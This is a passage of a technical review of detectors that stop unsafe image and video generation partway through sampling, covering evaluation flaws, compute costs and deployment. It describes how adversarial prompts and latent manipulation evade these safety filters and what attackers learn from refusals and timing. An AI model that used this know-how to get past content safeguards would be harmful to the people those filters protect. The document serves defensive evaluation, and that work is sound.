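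Some attacks don't disguise their wording. OpenAI's moderation service caught 95% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts with no false alarms, while IGD flagged 6% of harmless captions at the same detection rate. Zhang and colleagues explain that Ring-A-Bell prompts typically combine several explicit concepts with little harmless context. They also tested methods that suppress content instead of detecting it. Several worked well on I2P and MMA-Diffusion, but on Ring-A-Bell most produced a larger share of harmful images than the unmodified model. A provider should therefore look at the result for each attack, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

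Liu and colleagues tested Wukong on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, 200 from SneakyPrompt and 200 from Ring-A-Bell. They made one image from each prompt and had an AI model label the image. The reported AUROC was 0.83 on MMA-Diffusion, 0.88 on SneakyPrompt and 0.92 on Ring-A-Bell, while no text filter did better than 0.65. An AUROC of 0.83 means that Wukong ranks a harmful case below a harmless one about one time in six, compared with one in 22 on its own test set, so Liu and colleagues understate the loss of accuracy when they call it minimal.

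Another problem is that these figures look more like the share of prompts classified correctly than like AUROCs. A list of banned words scored between 0.18 and 0.33, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the prompts containing no banned words. But a filter that flags nothing gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A different measure could also explain why OpenAI's service scores 0.59 on Ring-A-Bell here and 0.9997 in IGD's test. If the figures are not AUROCs, Wukong's scores here are not comparable with its 0.95 elsewhere. The test includes no false alarm rate, which might have shown which measure was used.

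*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* tests LVD on four versions of SneakyPrompt, which differ in how they search for a working prompt. The versions supplied 79, 74, 76 and 156 prompts. Across the three video generators, accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.99 when LVD inspected 20 steps, and between 0.78 and 0.91 when it inspected three.

Pang and colleagues removed the harmless videos before this test, so "accuracy" means the detection rate, and a detector that flagged every video would score 1.00. In the earlier tests at the same 20-step setting, LVD flagged 2% to 13% of harmless videos, depending on the generator. The sets are also small, so a result of 91% on 76 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 95%.

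A separate experiment in the paper gives a useful baseline, because it uses the unaltered prompts that SneakyPrompt started from.

| Generator | Detected, unaltered prompts | Detected, four SneakyPrompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 97% | 91% to 99% |
| AnimateDiff | 96% | 92% to 97% |
| VideoCrafter | 91% | 93% to 96% |

As with IGD, changing the wording made little difference.

### Why new wording changes so little

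An attack on a text filter changes the wording of a prompt while trying to keep the image the same. If the attack works, the generator still has to draw a naked body, so the predicted noise and the latents still have to move towards one. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two t-SNE maps of sexual prompts and their Ring-A-Bell versions, which are separate in the map of encoded text but overlap in the map of predicted noise. The maps cover only one attack, and t-SNE can mislead, but the results in the tables support the same conclusion.

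Forbidden content must be present in the finished picture, but a detector at step 5 recognises only the early patterns that accompanied such content in its training data. Other routes to the same picture may look ordinary at step 5. Attacks on text filters were not designed to find such routes, so their failure against IGD is little evidence of how common such routes are.

The detectors may also react partly to the odd character strings that appear in some attack prompts but not in COCO captions. Harmless prompts containing similar strings would be a simple control, but none of the three papers reports one.

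### When the attack targets the detector

*SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a filter that recognises unsafe prompts, has separate research questions on how well the filter handles existing attacks and on what happens if the attacker has access to it. The papers on IGD, Wukong and LVD address only existing attacks. Yang and colleagues at Fudan report no adversarial test of FlowGuard.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* contains the clearest adaptive test of an in-generation detector. Han and Lee simulated an attacker who can change the prompt and slightly alter the latent partway through a run. They measured how well their probe still predicted the results of the slower pipeline it was trained to imitate. The last column shows how many final images a separate classifier, Q16, marked unsafe after the policy tried to correct the run.

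| What the attacker aims to influence | Probe's AUROC | Unsafe cases the probe missed | Unsafe final images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | not given |
| The picture | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| The picture and the probe's score | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| The picture, with the probe and policy running | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

The probe misses four times as many unsafe cases under the strongest attack as under none, although Han and Lee conclude that it stays robust. The second row is the most instructive, because that attacker has the same powers as the others but ignores the detector. Testing against only that attacker would have given a miss rate of 9%, about half of what an attacker who accounts for the whole system can achieve.

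These figures don't translate directly to a hosted service. Customers can't edit latents inside the provider's machines, so the simulated attacker is unusually powerful in that respect. But a real attacker can try many prompts, and the simulated changes to the latent were small. The miss rate also leaves out any picture that fooled the slower pipeline, and there is no false alarm rate.

Han and Lee also varied when the manipulation began, using 200 sexual prompts from I2P. The steps below count from pure noise.

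| Manipulation begins | Unsafe images, unmodified generator | Unsafe images, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Step 15 of 50 | 60% | 28% |
| Step 25 | 72% | 33% |
| Step 35 | 65% | 48% |

The policy removed more than half of the unsafe images in the first two cases but only about a quarter in the last. It acts every five steps, so it can act six more times after step 15 but only twice after step 35. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of late detection from that of late correction. A provider that stops the run needs only one alarm in time, so it might do better than these figures suggest.

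### What attackers can learn, and how a provider can respond

A user can learn roughly what the detector reacts to by trying enough versions of a request and comparing those that were refused with those that produced a picture. Displaying a risk score would reveal much more than a plain refusal. Response time also reveals something, since a refusal after one second probably comes from a different check than a refusal after ten.

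The provider can send the same short message after the same delay, whichever check fired. Stopping the run early still saves compute, even if the reply comes later. The uniform reply mainly inconveniences people whose harmless requests trigger an alarm. They wait longer for the refusal and don't find out what to change, so they need a way to ask for a review.

Limits on repeated attempts matter even for a very accurate detector. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 95% after sixty. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may fail however often the user repeats them, so these figures are only a rough guide. Limiting refused requests makes more sense than limiting all requests, because an artist may well make fifty harmless versions of one picture. Even this limit will affect users whose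 ordinary work keeps setting off false alarms, and a determined attacker can open more accounts.

Public generator weights weaken these limits. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, read every latent and make as many attempts as they like without the provider noticing. If the detector is also public, they can test those attempts against it. Liu and colleagues have released Wukong's code, and Pang and colleagues have released their code and video dataset. A provider can respond by training its own detector on private examples and keeping the weights secret, but this makes the detector harder for outside researchers to audit. Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, because detectors trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

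An early check can also miss small details that form late, whether or not anyone intends it. The provider can check several steps, chosen at random so that an attacker doesn't know which ones will be checked.

Suppose a detector works at ten different steps, and a manipulated run looks harmless at six of them. If the service always checks the same three steps, and those are among the six, the run passes every time. If it draws three of the ten at random, the run passes only when all three are among the six:

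$$\frac{6}{10}\times\frac{5}{9}\times\frac{4}{8}=\frac{1}{6}$$

Someone who can try four times still has roughly an even chance of success, so random checks work best with a limit on attempts.

To check at random steps, the provider also needs a detector trained and calibrated for every step it might pick. FlowGuard's classifier was trained on steps 20 to 49, so one classifier could cover that range, whereas LVD needs a separate set of detectors for each step. Every extra check takes time and can add false alarms, and the benefit may be small. In tests without an attack, Han and Lee found that acting more often than every five steps only slightly lowered the share of unsafe images.

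A check on the finished image can catch content that appeared after the last early check, but it requires a complete run and adds its own false alarms. Pang and colleagues combined LVD with their output filter, weighting the two verdicts equally. On ordinary MagicTime requests, with LVD inspecting ten steps, this raised the detection rate from 84% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 4%. On AnimateDiff, neither rate changed. They didn't test the combination on adversarial prompts. An image filter adds little if it misses the same images as the early detector, which is more likely when both were trained on the same labels.

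The final check can also supply training data. When it stops a picture that the early detector passed, a reviewer can confirm the label and add the run to the next training set, along with confirmed reports from users. This takes reviewers' time and has to continue, because attackers can adapt to each retrained detector. Retraining also shifts the scores, so the provider has to reset the threshold and remeasure the false alarm rate. The provider should also keep older attacks in the test set, because a detector that learns to catch new attacks may start missing older ones.

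### What a fair test looks like

Before testing, the provider should freeze the detector and its threshold and write down what each attacker is assumed to know. Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the service's output but none of its internal values, which describes most customers. A stronger attacker also knows the detector's design and has the generator's weights. The strongest has the detector itself. Testing all three shows how much the service relies on secrecy. A leak of the detector would be serious if the first attacker rarely evades it but the third often does.

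The test also needs a fixed number of attempts per target, meaning each forbidden picture the attacker wants, with results reported at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. The success rate is the share of targets the attacker obtains. Suppose testers pursue 200 targets with up to 50 attempts each. For 80 targets, at least one attempt gets past the detector, but for 50 of those 80, every delivered picture is harmless. The attacker has obtained 30 of the 200 targets, or 15%.

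An attack succeeds only if the picture is both harmful and delivered, so a picture blocked by a later filter doesn't count. People who don't know the detector's score should judge whether the delivered pictures are harmful. Counting every bypass as a success would exaggerate the danger by giving a rate of 40%, while dividing the 30 successes by all 10,000 possible attempts would give 0.3% and hide it.

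Testers should also run the same attacks with the detector off and the other filters on. If 120 of the 200 succeed, the detector has cut the success rate from 60% to 15%. If only 35 succeed, most of the protection comes from something other than the detector.

These results should be reported with the false alarm rate at the same threshold, measured separately on ordinary harmless requests and on harmless requests worded as strangely as the attack prompts. If the detector flags 1% of the ordinary requests and 60% of the oddly worded ones, it is partly responding to odd wording, and an attack that produces prompts in fluent English may get through.

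Even with no successes out of 200, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to similar targets, the attacks tested and the number of attempts allowed. The provider should also repeat the test whenever the generator changes, because a detector's performance can differ between generators. When set to detect 95% of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the version of IGD for Stable Diffusion 1.4 flagged 2.6% of harmless captions, and the version for 2.1 flagged 22.6%. The provider should run the attacks on an isolated copy of the service and share successful prompts only with the people who need them to fix the detector.

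## Fitting the check into a running service

Even a detector that withstands attacks has to run on every request, and most requests are harmless. It slows each harmless request slightly and saves time only on the runs it stops.

### When a check pays for itself

Liu and colleagues timed each part of Wukong while generating with Stable Diffusion XL on one RTX A5000 graphics card. Setup took 0.401 seconds, each denoising step 0.140, the classifier 0.124 and the final decode 0.457. Generating an image in 50 steps without a check therefore takes 0.401 + 50 × 0.140 + 0.457 = 7.9 seconds. If Wukong stops the run at step 10, setup, nine full steps, most of the tenth and the classifier take 1.9 seconds in total.

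Liu and colleagues claim that Wukong is more than five times faster than generating an image and then checking it, which they say takes "over 10 seconds". Their timings for the generator add up to only 7.9 seconds, so the image classifier would have to take more than two seconds. Without the classifier's time, the speedup is about four times. Either speedup applies only to requests that Wukong stops.

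Every request that passes costs 0.124 seconds more than before. The check saves computing time overall only if the share of requests it stops is larger than

$$p = \frac{c}{R}$$

where $c$ is the time the check takes and $R$ is the generator's remaining time at that point. After Wukong's check at step 10, the generator still has 6.08 seconds of work to do, so $p$ = 0.124 / 6.08, or about 2%. Setup time doesn't matter here, because every request has already paid for it.

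Some newer generators need only a few steps. If Wukong checked a four-step generator at step 2, with the same time for each part, only 0.76 seconds of work would remain. The check would then have to stop about 16% of requests to save as much time as it adds.

| | 50 steps, check at step 10 | 4 steps, check at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image, no check | 7.86 s | 1.42 s |
| Stopped request | 1.90 s | 0.78 s |
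| Saved by each stop | 5.96 s | 0.64 s |
| Added to each completed request | 0.124 s | 0.124 s |
| Share of stops needed to break even | 2.0% | 16.3% |

The four-step column is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that Wukong can detect anything useful at step 2 of a four-step model. Fast models also often skip classifier-free guidance. If that halved the time of each step, the break-even share would rise to about 20%. Few services would see that high a share of harmful requests, so saving computing time is a poor reason to add an early check to a few-step model. A provider might still want one to look for abnormal sampling, or to prevent certain pictures from ever being fully generated.

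The figures in both columns are for a card that handles one image at a time, runs a single check per image, and has another request waiting to use the time a stop frees up. With checks at steps 5, 10 and 15, a request that passes would go through all three, and the break-even share for the 50-step model would be between 5% and 7%, depending on which check stops most of the runs.

The classifier's running time may be the easiest part to improve. The classifier takes slightly longer than the part of the tenth step that runs before it, even though the generator is a far larger network, so much of its 0.124 seconds could be overhead, such as moving data or starting up. Cutting the time to 0.01 seconds would lower the break-even shares to 0.2% and 1.3%. The provider could also run the classifier on a second card while the generator continues. The result would arrive before step 11 finished, so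 harmless users would wait no longer, but the check would still take up time on the second card.

### False alarms look like savings

The break-even calculation counts every stopped request as a saving, even if the request was harmless. The next table applies Wukong's timings to the earlier example of a million requests, 1% of them harmful, with a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones. Without a check, the million images would take about 2,180 hours of computing.

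| False alarm rate | Requests stopped | Harmless share of stops | Effect on computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,490 | 9% | 17 hours more |
| 1% | 19,400 | 51% | 2 hours more |
| 5% | 59,000 | 84% | 65 hours less |

The worst detector appears to save the most time because it refuses 49,500 people who made harmless requests. Many of them would probably try again. If each retried once and succeeded, the service would lose about 45 hours instead of saving 65.

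A provider should therefore calculate the savings from correct stops alone and count wrong stops as a loss. On that basis, the check probably won't save computing time on a service where 1% of requests are harmful. But the 17 extra hours in the first row are less than 1% of the total, which many providers would accept for a second layer of protection. The same formula applies to video, where runs are longer and the full decoder used by Latent Variable Defense (LVD) makes $c$ much larger.

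### Why FlowGuard reports much larger savings

FlowGuard (Yang et al.) reports that, compared with the generator's own decoder, its linear decoder cuts the time to make a preview from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory by over 97%. But Wukong measured a complete decode at only 0.457 seconds, about one eighteenth of 8.1, on a much slower card than the H100s in the FlowGuard server.

The standard decoder took about 8 seconds for one picture but less than 50 seconds for a batch of 50, which is consistent with a fixed time of roughly 7 seconds plus a little under a second for each picture. The fixed part might be the time to load the decoder onto the card. A running service would load the decoder once and keep it loaded, rather than loading it for every request.

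The memory saving depends on batch size too. For one picture, the standard decoder used about 3,100 MiB and the linear one less than 500 MiB, a reduction of at least 84%. For 50 pictures, the standard decoder needed over 28,000 MiB, and the linear one reduced that by over 98%. A provider that previews large batches would benefit, since 28,000 MiB exceeds an RTX A5000's memory. However, the service still needs the standard decoder for every picture it delivers, so its peak memory won't fall if that decoder runs on the same card with the same batch size.

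The choice of baseline can decide whether a check looks worthwhile. Suppose a service with Wukong's step times makes a preview at step 20 of 50, when 4.66 seconds of work remain. It would have to stop about 4% of requests to break even with a 0.2-second preview, or about 10% with a 0.457-second decode. It could never break even with an 8.1-second decode, because finishing the picture would take less time. These figures leave out FlowGuard's image classifier, whose time Yang and colleagues don't report. A provider should time the whole check on its own hardware, at its usual batch size, after a few warm-up runs.

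### Stopping one picture in a batch

Services often generate several pictures together to use the graphics card more efficiently. If the detector flags one picture in a batch of eight, the service still has to finish the other seven. At a stop rate of 2%, about 15% of such batches would contain at least one flagged picture, but almost none would have all eight flagged. A system that can only stop whole batches would therefore either save almost no computation, if it waited for all eight to be flagged, or refuse harmless requests because of someone else's prompt, if it stopped at the first flag.

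The simplest approach keeps the flagged image in the batch until denoising ends and then discards it, which saves only the decoding step. The service could instead remove the image from the batch and continue with the rest. If guidance processes two copies of each latent, one with the prompt and one without, the service has to remove both.

Removing one picture from a batch saves less time than stopping a picture that runs alone. Suppose each step takes 0.04 seconds plus 0.10 seconds for each picture in the batch. A picture running alone takes 0.14 seconds per step, but removing one from a batch of eight saves 0.10 seconds. Over 40 remaining steps, that saves 4 seconds instead of 5.6. Some services compile the model for a fixed batch size to make it faster. They would have to replace the removed picture with a dummy, so they would save only the decoding time.

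It is better to fill the gap with a waiting request. The network receives the noise level as an input, so in principle one picture can be at step 1 while others in the same batch are at step 11. The serving software has to track each picture's step separately, and the pictures usually need to be the same size. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing any of these arrangements, so the break-even figures for single images are probably optimistic for a busy service.

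### What to do after an alarm

Stopping the run saves the most time, but it turns every false alarm into a refusal, and nobody can see what the finished picture would have shown. If the provider stores the prompt, seed and settings, and the sampler is deterministic, it can later rerun a random sample of the stopped requests and have people judge the pictures. Rerunning 1,000 requests at Wukong's speed would take about 2.2 hours of computing.

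The service could also start again with a new seed. This suits prompts that produce harmful pictures only some of the time, since the user may get a harmless picture without noticing a problem. However, it gives an attacker a second attempt. If a prompt always produces forbidden content and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each run, one automatic retry raises the chance of a miss to nearly 10%.

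Redirecting the run avoids a refusal altogether. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang and colleagues use LVD's alarm to switch on Safe Latent Diffusion, the safety guidance that Schramowski and colleagues developed alongside the I2P prompts. Ordinary guidance pushes the sample away from the prediction with an empty prompt. After an alarm, the generator pushes it away from the prediction for an unsafe concept instead:

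$$\tilde\epsilon = \begin{cases} \hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}) & \text{after an alarm}\\ \hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is one less than the guidance scale $\gamma$ in the earlier formula. Suppose the network predicts 0.3 with the prompt, 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.28 for the unsafe concept, and $w$ is 6. The result is normally 0.9, but after an alarm it is 0.42. The predictions for the prompt and the unsafe concept are nearly equal at this location, so the generator no longer amplifies what they share.

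Safe Latent Diffusion normally compares the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe concept to determine when to apply its guidance. It waits until after some warm-up steps because the two predictions differ a lot early in a run. LVD is already fairly accurate during the warm-up, so it can trigger the guidance earlier.

On its own, the guidance leaves many harmful videos unchanged. Depending on the generator, it removed the nudity from 43–67% of unsafe videos at its weakest setting and 75–86% at its strongest. Pang and colleagues report that adding LVD's trigger to the weak or medium setting further reduced the share of unsafe videos on all three generators. They don't measure how the combination changes harmless videos, which a provider would most want to know before replacing a refusal with an altered video. The trigger also has to inspect every step, and if each inspection requires a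 decode, the extra time could be considerable. Han and Lee's learned policy adjusts a run as it proceeds with less computation.

Alternatively, the service can finish the picture and hold it until a slower, more accurate classifier has examined it. This saves no generation time, but a false alarm only delays the user if the second classifier corrects it. Human review makes sense for the few cases that remain uncertain, and the reviewer needs a finished picture. Some material is illegal to store even for review, so the provider needs legal advice on what it may keep before it sets up a review queue.

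A service can use two thresholds to combine these responses. Suppose a strict threshold catches 50% of harmful requests with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and a looser one catches 95% with a 5% false alarm rate. If the service stops runs above the strict threshold and holds those between the two, then out of a million requests, 1% of them harmful, it would stop 5,990 and hold 53,010. People would need 147 hours to review the held pictures at ten seconds each, so a second classifier should examine them first.

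These responses suit alarms about content. An alarm about abnormal sampling should go to the engineers who maintain the model.

### Combining an early check with an output filter

Combining two filters can reduce false alarms or missed detections, depending on the rule used to combine them. Pang and colleagues, for example, weight LVD and their output classifier equally. The table shows this combination's results on MagicTime when LVD inspects three steps.

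| Filter | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier alone | 98% | 44% |
| LVD alone | 91% | 10% |
| Both combined | 90% | 5% |

Compared with the output classifier, the combination cuts the false alarm rate from 44% to 5% and lowers the detection rate by eight points. LVD alone achieves most of that reduction in false alarms. Compared with LVD, the combination lowers the false alarm rate by five points, or about ten videos in a test of this size, and the detection rate by one point.

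Pang and colleagues don't state what combined score raises an alarm. The three-step result looks as if both filters had to flag a video. If their errors were independent, this rule would flag 0.44 × 0.10 = 4.4% of harmless videos and 0.98 × 0.91 = 89% of unsafe ones, very close to the measured rates. But it can't explain the ten-step result, because there the combination caught more unsafe videos than LVD did. Anyone copying the method would need to check the rule in the released code.

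Raising an alarm when either filter fires would have the opposite effect. If their errors were independent, the same two filters would catch 99.8% of unsafe videos but flag about half of the harmless ones. A service applies this rule when an early check can stop a run and a later output filter can also refuse the result. Each filter then needs a threshold strict enough to keep the combined false alarm rate within the provider's limit.

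If the service blocks a video only when both filters flag it, the early check can't stop generation by itself, because the output filter needs the finished video. It can still reduce the number of videos the output filter has to check, to about 11% at LVD's error rates if 1% of requests are harmful. The other 89% would reach users without a second check, including 9% of the harmful videos.

Adding another filter that can refuse requests may reduce unsafe output but block more permitted requests. In an addendum on 4o image generation, OpenAI (2025) reports tests on thousands of conversations in which people had tried to defeat the safeguards. With filters on prompts and finished images, the system produced unsafe output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused permitted requests in 5.9%. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The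 conversations were adversarial, so ordinary users would presumably meet fewer refusals.

### What OpenAI discloses about its checks

OpenAI's recent system cards, which describe a product's risks and safeguards, describe checks before and after generation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the text and any uploaded image, and then the final picture before the user can see it. The card for version 2.0, published in April 2026, describes the same two checks. The monitor is a model trained to reason about content policies, and it can block the request at either point.

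In September 2025, OpenAI described a longer list of checks for its video generator Sora 2. Safety models examined prompts, output video frames, audio transcripts, comments and written scene descriptions. According to SecurityBrief Asia, a technology news site, the guardrails were meant to block unsafe material "before it is produced" by checking prompts, generated frames and transcripts. Despite that wording, this too appears to be a check on output rather than during sampling, because a frame is a decoded picture. Automated systems scanned videos again when users shared them to the feed, where a slower check wouldn't have kept anyone waiting for a video.

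None of these descriptions includes a check on latents. OpenAI may still run one without disclosing it, since a company has good reason not to tell attackers how its detectors work. Some of its image generators may also not be diffusion models, in which case they would have no denoising steps to inspect. The descriptions cover only OpenAI, so they aren't evidence of what Google, Midjourney or Black Forest Labs do. They also go out of date quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6 of ChatGPT Images.

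### An order of deployment

A provider should begin by logging alarms without acting on them. The detector runs on live requests and records its score, the denoising step, the generator version and the settings, while the existing filters make all the decisions. After a few weeks, the provider can see how often the detector disagrees with the output filter, have people judge the disagreements, and calibrate the threshold on real traffic. It can also measure the added time at busy hours, which a test on an idle GPU would underestimate.

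The provider should restrict access to these logs and delete entries on a schedule, because prompts and seeds, if logged, could let anyone with the model recreate the pictures.

Next, an alarm can send the finished picture to a stronger image check. The early detector still can't refuse a request by itself, so a false alarm only adds time. The provider can also count how many harmful pictures the early detector finds that the ordinary output filter would have missed. If there are almost none, and the expected saving in computing time is small, the provider may reasonably stop there.

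If the results are good, the service can begin stopping flagged runs on a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, using the strict threshold and only the harm category that the detector handles best. It should still let a random sample of flagged runs finish, but withhold the pictures until they pass the image check. Without that sample, the provider could not measure false alarms once the detector began stopping runs. The provider should add successful appeals against refusals to the next calibration set.

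The provider can then add categories and traffic gradually while keeping the output filter in place. It should decide in advance what happens when the detector crashes or responds too slowly. Letting the generation continue is sensible while the output filter is running, since refusing every request would let a fault in one small classifier cause an outage. Engineers also need a switch that returns the detector to logging only, without restarting the service. They should use it whenever they install a new generator or change the sampler or step count, and leave the detector in that mode until they have recalibrated it.
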